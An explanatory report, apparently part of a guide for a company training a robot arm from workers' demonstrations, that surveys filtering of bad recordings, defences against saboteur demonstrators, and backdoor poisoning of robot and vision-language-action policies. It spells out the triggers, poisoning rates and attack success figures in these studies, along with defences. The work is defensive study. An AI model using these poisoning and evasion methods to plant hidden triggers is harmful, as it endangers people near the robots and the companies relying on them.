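If the robot fails often, the same 100 rollouts are enough for CUPID, which then needs only computing time. CUPID suits a task that needs precision or a robot that fails in a consistent way, and it works even if the robot never succeeds. Demo-SCORE is better for a company with little computing power, provided the rollouts come from four or five stages of training and include both successes and failures. If the arm isn't available, someone accountable can check 10 to 20 recordings per task, including at least two of each method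 in use. The company can then use PICKER if it is adapting a vision-language-action model that can already partly do the task, or RoboDrop if the task is new to the model.

Whichever method is used, sorting demonstrations by length is worth including in the comparison because it takes almost no extra work. But it would be most likely to remove the new hire's demonstrations and recordings that include a recovery from a mistake.

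How much to remove is still an open question, which Agia and colleagues leave to future work. The *CuraEval* results are a reason for caution, so the company could try removing 50 and then 125 of the 500 recordings for a task. It should score the recordings with two separately trained policies and remove only those that rank near the bottom in both runs. If each run flags 125, both would flag about 31 of the same recordings by chance. An overlap of 80 would be worth acting on, but 35 would mean the scores are mostly noise. Recordings of recoveries should stay in unless someone has watched them and found a fault.

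The company then has to retrain to find out whether the removal helped. For each task, it should compare three policies: one trained on all the recordings, one on the filtered set, and one on a set with the same number of recordings removed at random. If the filtered policy outperforms the full one but only matches the random-removal one, the filter has not identified harmful recordings. The gain may have come from something else, such as more passes over each remaining recording.

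All three policies need the same number of training steps, and the company should decide in advance which version of each policy it will test, because that choice can affect which policy looks best. When Xu, Chen and colleagues reported the best version of each policy over 50 rollouts in *CuraEval*, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the recordings appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final versions over 200 rollouts, the policy trained on all the recordings did slightly better, at 80.5% compared with 79.5%.

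With 100 rollouts per policy from fresh starting layouts, the comparison takes ten hours for both tasks. At success rates around 80%, a lead of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance, and in that case the company should keep all the recordings. It should also test each policy from a few awkward starting positions, such as a jammed or dropped part, because an average over ordinary layouts wouldn't show whether a policy had lost the ability to recover from them.

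Someone should watch the rejected recordings before the company archives them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents influence scores as a way to diagnose failures as well as to filter data, and diagnosing the problem may be more useful than removing the recordings. If most of them show the same grip, the workers can learn a better one and record replacements. If most come from one worker, the company should talk to that worker.

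## Resisting demonstrators who deliberately teach the wrong behaviour

A worker who wants the robot to fail can demonstrate the job badly. They might drop parts from too high, take needless detours, or reach across the place where a colleague's hands will be. Unlike a backdoor, this sabotage shows in the robot's ordinary work, so the company will notice the damage sooner or later. But the company would rather keep the robot from learning the behaviour at all.

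The harm a saboteur can do depends on how many demonstrations they control, how far each one can depart from normal before somebody notices, and how much they know about the company's checks. A lone saboteur in the cell controls 100 of the 1,000 demonstrations. They know what normal work looks like because they do it every day, and they could learn how the filter works from colleagues whose demonstrations it rejected.

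### How much damage one demonstration in ten can do

*Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, varied the first two of these quantities and assumed the worst case for the third. The learner used a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which counts what happens in the demonstrations, such as visits to each place, and infers a reward that would lead a robot to produce the same counts.

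Each dataset held 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated agent crossing a grid, and a share $\delta$ of them came from an attacker with full knowledge of the task. The attacker chose demonstrations that earned as little true reward as possible while keeping their average tallies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Alipanah then trained an agent on the inferred reward and scored the agent by the true reward.

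In the main test, the agent had ten steps to walk past a cliff to a goal. It gained 10 units for reaching the goal, lost 10 for stepping into the cliff, and lost 1 for every step. With clean demonstrations it scored about 16, because an agent that arrives early can collect the goal's reward more than once. With 10% malicious demonstrations and the loosest limit on $\varepsilon$, the score fell by about 10 units, or nearly two thirds. Alipanah and Pant (2025) give this drop as their key result in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*. Random demonstrations had to make up about half the dataset to do as much harm.

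It is possible to work out what those malicious demonstrations must have looked like. If the learner reproduces the average tallies exactly, its score is a weighted average:

$$V_{\text{robot}}=(1-\delta)\,V_{\text{expert}}+\delta\,V_{\text{attacker}}$$

A fall from 16 to 6 at $\delta=0.1$ requires the attacker's demonstrations to score about −84. An agent can score that low in ten steps only by spending most of them in the cliff. The equivalent at the cell would be a worker throwing nearly every part on the floor, which a supervisor would notice without an algorithm.

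An attacker who has to look normal does much less damage. When Alipanah tightened the limit from 10 to 0.5, the agent still scored roughly 8 even when every demonstration was malicious, so by the formula a 10% share would lower the score by less than one unit. Alipanah and Pant also found that imitating the expert closely limited the damage even when the attacker supplied a large share of the data.

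This is encouraging, but how useful it is depends on what the tallies include. In this model the loss can't exceed $\delta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ measures how strongly the true reward depends on the tallies. If a small difference in the tallies greatly changes the reward, $\lVert w\rVert$ is large and the limit is too high to offer much protection. For example, leaving a clamp open changes only one moment out of several hundred but could ruin the part.

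In a second, larger grid, where mistakes mostly wasted time, the score fell more gradually. Alipanah also trained a network to compress each demonstration into a short list of numbers, to see whether this would separate the malicious demonstrations from the expert's. It did in the larger grid, but the two overlapped beside the cliff, so malicious demonstrations were harder to detect where mistakes did the most harm. These experiments used small grids and one learning algorithm, so the size of the losses doesn't predict how a robot arm would perform.

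### Medians instead of averages

Suppose nine workers release a part 10 cm above the tray and a tenth, a saboteur, releases it at 60 cm. The mean is 15 cm, and a policy that minimises squared error would learn to drop parts from that height. The median, the middle value when the heights are in order, is 10 cm however high the saboteur releases the part.

A real policy has no single height of which to take the median. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, therefore apply the idea to the prediction error. Their algorithm shuffles all the recorded moments, splits them into small batches and calculates the average error in each batch. It then finds the batch with the median error, adjusts the policy on that batch alone, and shuffles again for the next round. In the full version, it compares the policy with a rival policy $\pi'$:

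$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\ \operatorname*{median}_{j}\big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the average error on batch $j$. Each round also adjusts the rival to predict the median batch better than the policy does, so the policy can match the rival only by moving closer to the expert's behaviour.

The batches have to be small. If a share $\delta$ of the moments is corrupt, the method allows at most $1/(3\delta)$ moments in a batch, which is three when $\delta$ is 10%. Splitting 60,000 moments into threes gives 20,000 batches. Even if each of the 6,000 corrupt moments lands in a different batch, 14,000 batches remain clean, and because these are the majority, the corrupt batches cannot control the median.

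With larger batches, the saboteur can shift the median of the batch averages. If the company shuffles the 1,000 recorded release heights into batches of three, about 27% of the batches include at least one of the saboteur's, and the median is 10 cm. With batches of ten, about 65% include at least one, and the median rises to 15 cm, no better than the plain mean.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an attacker who may pick any recorded moments, up to a fixed share below one half, and replace them with anything at all. With probability at least $1-p$, up to a constant factor in $p$,

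$$\mathbb{E}_s\big\lVert\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big\rVert_{TV}^2=O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/p)}{N}+\tau\right)$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's, where 0 means identical and 1 means they never choose the same action. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $N$ is the number of recorded moments. The first term on the right shrinks as the company records more, but the second, $\tau$, does not, because it includes an amount proportional to the corrupt share, plus any error left if training stops short of the best solution.

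The method also tolerates less corruption than the limit of one half allows. A batch must contain at least one moment, so the rule on batch size can't be met once more than a third of the data is corrupt.

In tests on four simulated walking robots, the researchers replaced the actions in up to 20% of 60,000 moments in the training data with extreme or random ones. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, and when 15% of the data was corrupted, adding more data did not fix this. The robust version scored almost as well on corrupted data as cloning did on clean data.

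### When the corruption comes from one person

Those tests scattered the corruption at random, whereas a saboteur's bad actions come in runs, agree with one another, and lead naturally to the situations that follow. The theorem still covers this case because it holds whichever moments the attacker corrupts. But its limit is on the share of corrupted moments rather than saboteurs. If one worker in ten is a saboteur whose recordings are five times as long as each other worker's, that person supplies 36% of the moments, which exceeds the limit.

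The guarantee is also an average over all situations. A policy that copies the expert perfectly in 90% of situations and is completely wrong in the other 10% has an average squared distance of 0.1, the same order of error that the theorem allows when 10% of the data is corrupt. A saboteur can choose which situations that error falls in. Suppose one of ten workers is a saboteur, each worker records 100 demonstrations, and parts normally jam in one attempt out of 50. The nine honest workers' recordings contain about 18 jams. If the saboteur arranges a jam in every one of their own recordings and forces the part each time, they supply about 85% of the robot's examples of jams.

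The theorem also assumes that all the clean data comes from one expert policy. The cell has nine honest workers who may sort in different orders, and the proof does not show how to combine their demonstrations.

Grouping the data by worker would solve part of this problem. With one batch for each of the ten workers, a saboteur can spoil only one batch, however many moments they record, and the median stays reliable with up to four saboteurs. The company could also group the data by worker within each important situation, so that each worker who dealt with a jam counts once. Liu and colleagues did not test this version. With only a few workers per situation, the median batch may be poor training data, so this version is better suited to checking measured quantities, such as release heights, than to training the whole policy.

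### Looking for demonstrations that agree

A group at the University of New Hampshire weights whole demonstrations by how well they fit together. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1, and solve

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\pi}\ H_w(\pi)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_d w_d=M$$

The entropy $H_w$ measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are in the situations found in the weighted demonstrations. The inner step picks the most unpredictable policy that still matches those demonstrations on a chosen set of features, which avoids assumptions that the data do not support. The outer step then shifts weight to the demonstrations that make that policy most predictable. The company has to supply $M$, the number of demonstrations it is prepared to trust.

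Suppose three demonstrations fit a seal before closing a lid and a fourth leaves the seal out. If all four count equally, the policy fits the seal 75% of the time and has an entropy of 0.56. With $M=3$, the solution is to drop the fourth, because that brings the entropy to zero.

On a small grid, this method caught random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the good ones, because random demonstrations do not agree with each other. But it failed when most of the demonstrations were wrong in a consistent way.

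Hussein, Crowe and colleagues applied the method to a physical robot in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*. Three people made tea 12 times each, doing the steps in whatever order they liked, and a neural network recognised the steps from video. The researchers then added demonstrations that left out an ingredient. As these bad demonstrations accumulated, ordinary cloning chose the correct next step less and less often, while the weighted method's accuracy stayed steady until the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones. A YuMi robot then made the tea, using individual movements that people had taught it by physically guiding it.

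That version needed hand-picked features and a task with only 128 possible states. In *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, Hussein and Begum extended the approach to raw video. Their system cuts each video into steps, extracts features that describe how the scene changes over time, and looks for videos whose sequence does not fit the others. The researchers mixed ten correct tea-making videos with up to eight in which people followed instructions to skip the tea bag, the hot water or turning off the oven. The system caught every incorrect video, even when these made up 44% of the set, but 11% to 33% of the videos it flagged were correct. On a public set of salad-making videos, some of which the researchers had made incorrect by cutting out the dressing step, it again missed none but raised more false alarms.

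Removing the flagged videos also worked better than keeping them at a low weight. Ordinary cloning on the remaining videos produced correct actions more often than two methods that gave bad demonstrations less weight during training, one of them the group's own earlier method.

These are good results for missing steps, and a saboteur could skip a step on purpose. But Hussein and Begum designed the system to find missing steps, so it may well accept a worker who performs every step in order but drops the part from 60 cm. It also penalises honest people who do things differently. Some participants added sugar and milk before the tea bag, which the instructions allowed. The researchers labelled this less common order sub-optimal, and the system flagged every one of those videos too. In a mixed set, the system gave these videos weights between those of the usual order and the incorrect videos,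 but separating the groups required knowing in advance how many there were.

The same preference for agreement can let a minority control what the robot learns. Suppose six honest workers split evenly between starting with the large parts and starting with the small ones, while four saboteurs all skip the inspection at the start. Hussein and Begum suggest setting $M$ to half the number of demonstrations, which is five if each worker supplies one. The four saboteurs plus one honest worker give an entropy of 0.50, while any five honest workers split three to two and give 0.67. Because the first group has the lower entropy, the method would treat all four saboteurs as trustworthy. This attack fails if the ten agree on one order of work beforehand.

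### Saving the sound parts of a bad recording

A recording with one bad step may contain several good ones. The New Hampshire group's later work, including Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, concentrates on mistakes that ordinary users make by accident. The newest method discards only the faulty steps. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, first give low weights to whole demonstrations whose actions, path or end point differ from the majority's. They then cut every demonstration into steps, for instance where the gripper opens, and use the better demonstrations to learn what is normal for each step. A moment $z$ gets the score

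$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for that step and $\Sigma$ describes the spread around it. This is the distance from normal, measured in units of ordinary variation. If honest workers release parts at heights from 6 to 14 cm, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.7, then a release at 60 cm scores 18 and one at 14 cm scores 1.5. The method averages the scores over each step and discards a fixed number of the highest-scoring steps, which the user has to choose. If the number is too high, it throws out sound work.

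Sojib and colleagues report that filtering the data produced better policies, both in simulation and on a Franka arm, but none of their demonstrators was trying to get past the filter. In the simulated tasks, the mistakes came from five people with no technical background. On the physical arm, two of the researchers acted out common mistakes, because letting novices make real ones posed a safety risk.

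*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) addresses hostile demonstrators by relying on a set of demonstrations guaranteed to be clean, instead of trusting the majority. The method divides every demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with the corresponding clean ones, measuring how often it contains the same actions in the same situations and how far apart the two paths run. A classifier uses both measures to accept or reject the part. If a rejected part earns nearly as much reward as the clean version, the method accepts it anyway, so the robot can still learn from someone who has found a new way to do the job. The robot then learns a separate small policy for each part of the task and chains these policies together.

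Dasgupta tested this on a simulated moon landing, using 1,000 recordings, some of which had actions altered by an attacker. When 30% of the recordings were altered, the rewards hardly changed even without a defence, but at 60% and 90% they dropped sharply. In the Waterloo experiment, 10% was enough to cause a large loss. The two experiments used different tasks, learning methods and attackers. Alipanah's attacker optimised whole demonstrations against the learner, whereas most of Dasgupta's attacks changed a stretch of actions in the stored file. Saying that a robot can tolerate a certain percentage of bad data therefore means little without describing who produces that data.

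For the cell, the company could split each assembly recording into picking up, carrying and releasing. If a worker's only fault is the height of release, the company can keep the other two parts of each recording. This is a sensible way to treat an honest mistake, but once the company has established that someone is sabotaging the robot, it should drop all of that person's recordings. The other nine workers have already supplied 900 recordings, so the saboteur's sound-looking parts add little, and keeping them means trusting that the filter found all the sabotage. Dasgupta points out that a hostile demonstrator may stay close to the clean recordings and go wrong only at a few key moments.

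### When the majority is wrong

Most of these defences assume that the typical demonstration is good. The release heights show how reliable a median can be under that assumption.

| Release heights of the ten workers | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine at 10 cm, one at 60 cm | 15 cm | 10 cm |
| Four at 10 cm, six at 60 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |
| Nine honest, spread evenly from 6 to 14 cm, and one saboteur at 14 cm | 10.4 cm | 10.5 cm |
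| Six honest, at 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14 cm, and four saboteurs at 14 cm | 11.6 cm | 13 cm |
| All ten honest, at 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |

When six workers collude, the median does worse than the mean because it gives the honest minority no weight. As with left-first and right-first insertion, the recordings alone can't show which group is right.

A saboteur who stays within the range of heights that honest workers use will pass any test for unusual recordings. One saboteur barely moves the median, but four together move it from 10 to 13 cm. As long as more than half of the workers are honest, the median can't leave the honest range, so the robot's height will be safe if every height in that range is. But if parts begin to chip at 12 cm, the honest workers were already chipping some, and the saboteurs have made the robot chip them every time.

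The situation in the last row can arise without a saboteur. If most demonstrators share a bad habit, these defences fail just as expertise estimates do. The consequence is more serious here, because a careful newcomer who lowers parts to 5 cm looks like an attacker, and the company may accuse the only person doing the job properly.

Dasgupta's method avoids the problem only to the extent that its trusted reference set is free of bad demonstrations. If the company draws that set from the same ten workers, it brings back the majority's habits. An engineer who drops parts from different heights and inspects them for damage can supply evidence that doesn't depend on how many demonstrators share a habit.

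### Protecting the cell

The most useful precaution is to set physical limits before anyone records a demonstration. For each task, the engineer should measure the few quantities that determine whether the work is safe and done properly, such as release height, gripping force, and speed near where people reach. The arm's controller can then enforce those limits whatever the policy has learned. The limits work even if all ten workers collude, but only against the kinds of harm the engineer thought of.

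The company should also give every worker the same total weight in training, so that nobody gains influence by recording slowly. It should check who supplied the recordings of rare but important situations, such as jams and dropped parts. If most of them come from one person, it should collect more from other people before training on them.

For hand-guided demonstrations, a short script can list each worker's median release height and speed from the joint recordings. A figure far from the other nine is a reason to ask the worker about it before changing any weight, as with a low expertise estimate. If the worker's method passes the engineer's tests, the recordings should stay.

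Robust training is a second line of defence, and its main setting is the largest share of bad data the company wants it to tolerate. Planning for two saboteurs among ten equally weighted workers means assuming 20% bad data, and the batch rule of Liu and colleagues then allows only one moment per batch. Planning for four exceeds what their method can handle. The company could instead take the median across workers for each measured quantity, which still works with four saboteurs, or rely on outside checks.

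Someone other than the ten demonstrators should decide how many demonstrations to trust and which steps to discard, as with labelling the reference set.

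## Finding and disarming hidden triggers

Unlike a robot trained on openly bad demonstrations, one with a backdoor works normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be an object on the bench, a word in the instruction or the arm's starting pose. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and lists backdoors among the threats to a robot's perception, planning and actions.

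Researchers use two numbers to measure how well a backdoor works. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without the trigger in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate is the share of rollouts with the trigger in which the robot does what the attacker wanted. An effective backdoor scores high on both, so a robot that carries one can pass an acceptance test that leaves the trigger out.

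### Why a few demonstrations are enough

Behaviour cloning uses anything in view that helps predict the recorded action. Suppose a roll of yellow tape lies on the bench in 10 of the cell's 1,000 demonstrations, and in those 10 the part goes into the wrong tray. The right tray is coded as 0 and the wrong tray as 1. A policy that couldn't see the tape would minimise squared error by predicting the average, 0.01, and the robot would use the right tray. The total squared error would be about 9.9.

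But the policy can see the tape, so it can reduce the error to zero by predicting 1 when the tape is there and 0 otherwise. The other 990 demonstrations don't prevent this because none of them contain the tape. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, call the result a shortcut, in which the trigger very reliably predicts the wrong action while ordinary scenes stay linked to ordinary actions.

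Like the saboteur who arranged jams, whoever plants a trigger gains influence by supplying most of the examples of one situation. Honest workers can weaken the backdoor, though not remove it, by recording their own examples of that situation. If each of the other nine records five demonstrations with the tape in view, there are 45 good examples against 10 bad ones, and the wrong tray makes up 18% of the tape recordings. A policy that learns a spread of actions would still choose the wrong tray almost one time in five.

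### What the attacker has to control

Published attacks assume very different kinds of access. In physical poisoning, someone places objects on the bench and performs a wrong action while the robot records. Any of the ten workers can do this without touching the stored files.

Editing the recordings requires access to the files, which an administrator, a data supplier or an intruder might have. An editor can do things that a worker can't, such as pairing an image with a movement that nobody made. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) assumes an attacker who can change anything in the dataset but cannot control training or look inside the trained policy. Its attack is "clean-label", meaning that it changes only the observations and leaves the recorded actions correct, so a reviewer looking for wrong actions would find none.

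An attacker who runs the training or supplies the pretrained model can also shape how the policy learns. Every company that downloads a vision-language-action model trusts whoever trained it with this control. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced INFUSE, an attack that hides a backdoor in parts of the model that later training barely changes. After further training on clean data, the robot still failed every run with the trigger, but succeeded in 93% to 98% of simulated runs without it.

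### Five altered recordings on factory arms

The experiment most similar to the cell is by Zhang and colleagues, who presented it at a robotics workshop in 2026. They used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task, the robot sorted grey and black screws into separate containers. In the other, it moved items from a table to a tray and arranged them by colour. The attack made the robot drop a black screw or a coil of solder wire while lifting it. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view.

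The researchers assumed an attacker who modifies the demonstration data but not the training process. They altered five demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 10%, which implies a set of about 50. They ran each robot ten times without the trigger and ten times with it.

| Arm and task | Successes without the trigger | Successful attacks with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
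| FANUC, collecting | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, collecting | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In total, the attack worked in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger, and the robots did their jobs in 37 of 40 runs without it. Ten runs are too few to rank the arms or the tasks. Zhang and colleagues give no results for a policy trained on unaltered data, so the left-hand column can't show whether the poisoning made the robots slightly worse at their jobs.

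The team then tried two defences on the sorting task, with five triggered runs for each setting. One was fine-tuning, which here means training the finished policy a little longer on sound data. With three different amounts of fine-tuning, the attack still worked in four, four and three of the five runs, and the robot completed the task in none of the 15.

The other defence cleaned the camera image before the policy received it. The robot then completed the task in all five runs, but the same row of results lists one successful attack in five. Either the robot dropped a screw and recovered, or the two counts come from different runs. Zhang and colleagues do not explain which. Even if the counts agreed, five runs would be weak evidence, since a defence that works only 60% of the time would succeed in all five about 8% of the time.

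### A word that stops the robot

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used a made-up command word as the trigger. They trained three copies of smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that runs on cheap hardware, to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. Each copy learned from 320 clean recordings plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. They made the poisoned recordings by editing stored clean ones, so this attacker also needs access to the files. They tested each copy 30 times with ordinary instructions and 90 times with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction.

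| Poisoned recordings added to 320 | Success, ordinary instruction | Success, trigger word included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned recordings, the trigger word sent the arm to a fixed pose and the robot did nothing useful. With one, the arm's predicted movements stayed close to normal, but the robot rarely placed the brick. Even the unpoisoned model (top row) lost nearly half its successes when the instruction contained a strange word, so the fair measure of one poisoned recording's effect is the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%, or from 25 successes in 90 to six. Each row also rests on a single trained model, and it is not very hard to make a robot fail when it already fails half the time.

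Three in 320 is roughly 1%. At the same rate, a saboteur would need to poison about ten of the cell's 1,000 recordings, a tenth of what one worker supplies. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether a larger dataset requires more poisoned recordings or whether a handful is always enough.

### A starting pose as the trigger

A trigger need not be visible in the scene. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a slight change in the arm's starting pose as the trigger. The researchers poisoned 10% of the recordings and tested five policies on five tasks with a low-cost arm. The arm failed in about 90% to 98% of attempts from the trigger pose, compared with 3% to 21% from the normal pose.

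This attacker edits the dataset without knowing which model the company will train. They must also set the arm's pose later, which Guo, Jiang and colleagues argue a maintenance technician could do during routine calibration. Image-based defences barely affected the attack. Compressing the camera images to 50% quality significantly reduced the robot's ordinary performance, but the attack still worked 86% of the time.

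### What control of training adds

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the robot carry out a different task from start to finish, which is harder than making it fail. For instance, it might pick up a cup and place it on a plate when the instruction was about a bowl. They poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations. Their attacker runs the training, and can therefore adapt the trigger to the model and change how the model learns from the poisoned recordings.

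In simulation, four vision-language-action models completed the attacker's task in 75% to 80% of triggered runs on average. Two rival attacks that only mix poisoned recordings into ordinary training succeeded in about 8% to 18%. This gap should reassure a company that does its own training, but less than it first appears.

The rival attacks seldom steered the robot to the attacker's goal, but they ruined the instructed task in 70% to 94% of triggered runs on average. Unpoisoned models failed in 6% to 32% of runs with the same object in view. The attacks also work better when more of the data is poisoned, and a single worker at the cell controls 10% of it. In one setting, a trigger adapted to the model reached 68.8% even when sound and poisoned recordings updated the same part of the model. An attacker who knows which public model the company uses might therefore get much of the benefit without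 running the training.

Huang and colleagues trained a physical arm on 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs and failed the instructed one in 72 of 80. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 48 of 80, a 40% failure rate. In *AttackVLA* (2025), an earlier test on a Franka arm, a backdoor for multi-step tasks reached its target 50% of the time, and the robot's success rate without the trigger was 60%. The attacks succeeded less often on real robots than in simulation, but the real robots were also less reliable at their ordinary work.

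### Tampering that appears only in generated data

Some developers generate extra demonstrations from their recordings with a world model, a system that generates video of what a robot might do next or predicts the result of an action. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives attackers another way to compromise a robot. The attacker sells recordings of safe behaviour after altering the images in ways people cannot easily see. A robot trained directly on those recordings would behave well, but the harm appears when a world model uses them to generate new demonstrations.

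The attacker edits only images but needs full access to a copy of the world model, which is realistic if anyone can download the model. The researchers had a world model generate clips of a robot in everyday scenes, each with one dangerous object. The robot mishandled the object in an average of 42% of clips when the instructions were vague and the camera angle was unfamiliar, compared with 4% when the instructions were specific and the angle was familiar.

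Rathbun and colleagues planted a complete backdoor only in a simple simulated navigation task, with a policy that learned by trial and error. Their work on vision-language-action models is a proof of concept, because the generated recordings were too poor to train on. The automatic safety filters they tried were unreliable or useless. A company that uses generated demonstrations should therefore check them as well as the originals, and prefer precise instructions.

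### Whether a worker could do this alone

None of these experiments tests a person who only acts in front of the robot, without touching the files or the training. How much that matters depends on the attack. A person working at a bench could not pair recorded images with reversed movements, as Guo, Jiang and colleagues did, or freeze the picture for the whole recording, as Bühler and Schutera did.

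The factory-arm attack, by contrast, used real objects as triggers, and its wrong movements had to be within the robot's physical limits. A worker could put a similar object on the bench and let go of a screw. The object's position, the light and the timing would vary more than in an edited file, which might weaken the link between trigger and action. The variation might also help the attack by teaching the policy to recognise the object in many positions.

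This evidence therefore doesn't show physical poisoning by one demonstrator, but nothing about how policies learn rules it out. The company should assume it can happen, but give more weight to threats from its data suppliers and pretrained model, for which the evidence is stronger.

### Inspecting the recordings

Watching all 1,000 recordings takes about 17 hours if each lasts a minute, or half that at double speed. Checking a random sample is faster but can miss a small number of poisoned recordings. If 10 of the 1,000 are poisoned, a random check of 100 has a 35% chance of missing them all. If only three are poisoned, the chance is 73%.

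A reviewer would catch some of the attacks easily. A recording whose picture never moves looks broken, and a search of the instructions would turn up an unexplained command word. A worker who drops a screw on purpose produces a failed demonstration, which the company should reject anyway. So a saboteur at the bench needs a wrong action that looks right. A reviewer who knows which part belongs in which tray is much harder to fool than one who checks only that the part landed in a tray.

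Reviewing the video can miss a trigger if somebody can edit the files. The images may show a worker carrying the part correctly while the stored movements would open the gripper midway through the carry. Replaying the stored movements on the arm, as Sun and colleagues did to confirm their participants' demonstrations, would expose this. A quicker check is a script that flags any recording in which the gripper opens away from a tray.

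The company can also make edits to recordings hard to hide. When a recording ends, the recorder can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company stores the codes where nobody with access to the recordings can rewrite them, and checks every file against its code before training. This would reveal later edits to the cell's own data, including clean-label ones. It doesn't affect what a worker does in front of the camera, and it can't show whether a supplier edited recordings before delivery.

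### Comparing scenes and outcomes by demonstrator

Filters based on the robot's performance will usually miss a backdoor. It is better to look for the pattern the attacker has to create, in which something in the scene appears together with an unusual action, mostly in one person's demonstrations.

For each recording, the company can list the objects in view, the words of the instruction, the arm's starting pose and where the part ended up. Image-recognition software can do most of this. Suppose the yellow tape appears in 12 of one worker's 100 recordings and in three of the other 900. The part goes into the scrap tray in 11 of those 12, compared with four of the same worker's other 88. That is worth investigating, but it isn't proof of a hidden trigger, because the worker may use the tape to mark faulty parts, which belong in the scrap tray.

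The company can test directly whether the robot has learned the trigger by training the policy and running it from the same layouts with and without the tape, using the same sound parts. If the trigger works as often as it did on Huang and colleagues' arm, the chance of it failing in five runs in a row with the tape is only 1.4%. If it works in 15% of runs, as the rival attacks did in simulation, that chance rises to 44%, so testing a suspicious object takes at least 20 runs. The arm needs guards around it during these runs, and nobody should be within reach.

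The comparison can't find a trigger that the software doesn't list, such as a pattern of light or a mark on the part itself. With hundreds of objects and words to compare, some will coincide with odd actions by chance. The comparison is also untested as a defence. Bühler and Schutera leave dataset auditing to future work and call it an open question how few poisoned recordings an auditor could detect.

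It may be easier to keep possible triggers away from the policy. If workers choose instructions from a fixed menu, nobody can add an extra word. If the arm moves itself to a set starting pose and checks its joints before every task, a slightly wrong pose cannot persist unless somebody has also tampered with the sensors. Cropping the camera image to the working area hides objects at the edge of the bench, but the crop has to be the same in training and in use.

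### Cleaning the image while the robot works

The live cleaning on the factory arms is a flexible form of cropping. The software separates the task's objects from the rest of the workspace, then finds suspicious areas in the background using the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image affect its output. It removes those areas before the policy chooses a movement. The cleaning hardly slowed the work. In ten minutes on a powerful graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles with cleaning and 31 without. On a small onboard computer, it completed 29 with cleaning and 32 without.

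Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only visual triggers in the background. It does not alter the task's objects, so it would miss a trigger on a part or on the robot's arm. It also does not address triggers in words.

TrustVLA, a defence by Fu and colleagues, works without information about which objects belong to the task. It measures how the model's internal uncertainty varies across the image during clean runs. In the attacks they studied, a trigger made the uncertainty unusually even. When TrustVLA detects this, it covers small areas of the image one at a time. If covering an area brings the measurement back to normal, it paints that area over to match the surroundings. If it finds no such area, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

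In simulation, this worked well against two attacks in which the attacker controls the model or its training, and gave no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each. Ordinary image compression and added noise had no effect. In a test on a physical arm, the trigger was a purple block.

| Task on the physical arm | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
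| Strawberries into a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Blocks onto a plate, then stacked | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The defence restored most of the performance lost to the trigger. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a company renting a model over the internet may not have. It also assumes that the trigger fills a small, separate part of the image.

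A later paper, *TMT* (2026), introduces a detector that learns from the robot's own trigger-free runs. It raises an alarm when the model's inputs look unusual or when the data change unexpectedly as they pass through the model. Its performance depended heavily on the attack. On simulated tasks it had not encountered before, it caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for three attacks, and wrongly flagged 0.6%, 9% and 0% of clean runs.

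TrustVLA matched it on the first attack. On the second, in which the robot smoothly pursues a different goal, TrustVLA caught 18% of triggered runs and flagged half of the clean ones. The second attack uses poisoned demonstrations with a physical object as the trigger, so it is closer to what a worker might do than the attacks Fu and colleagues designed their defence against.

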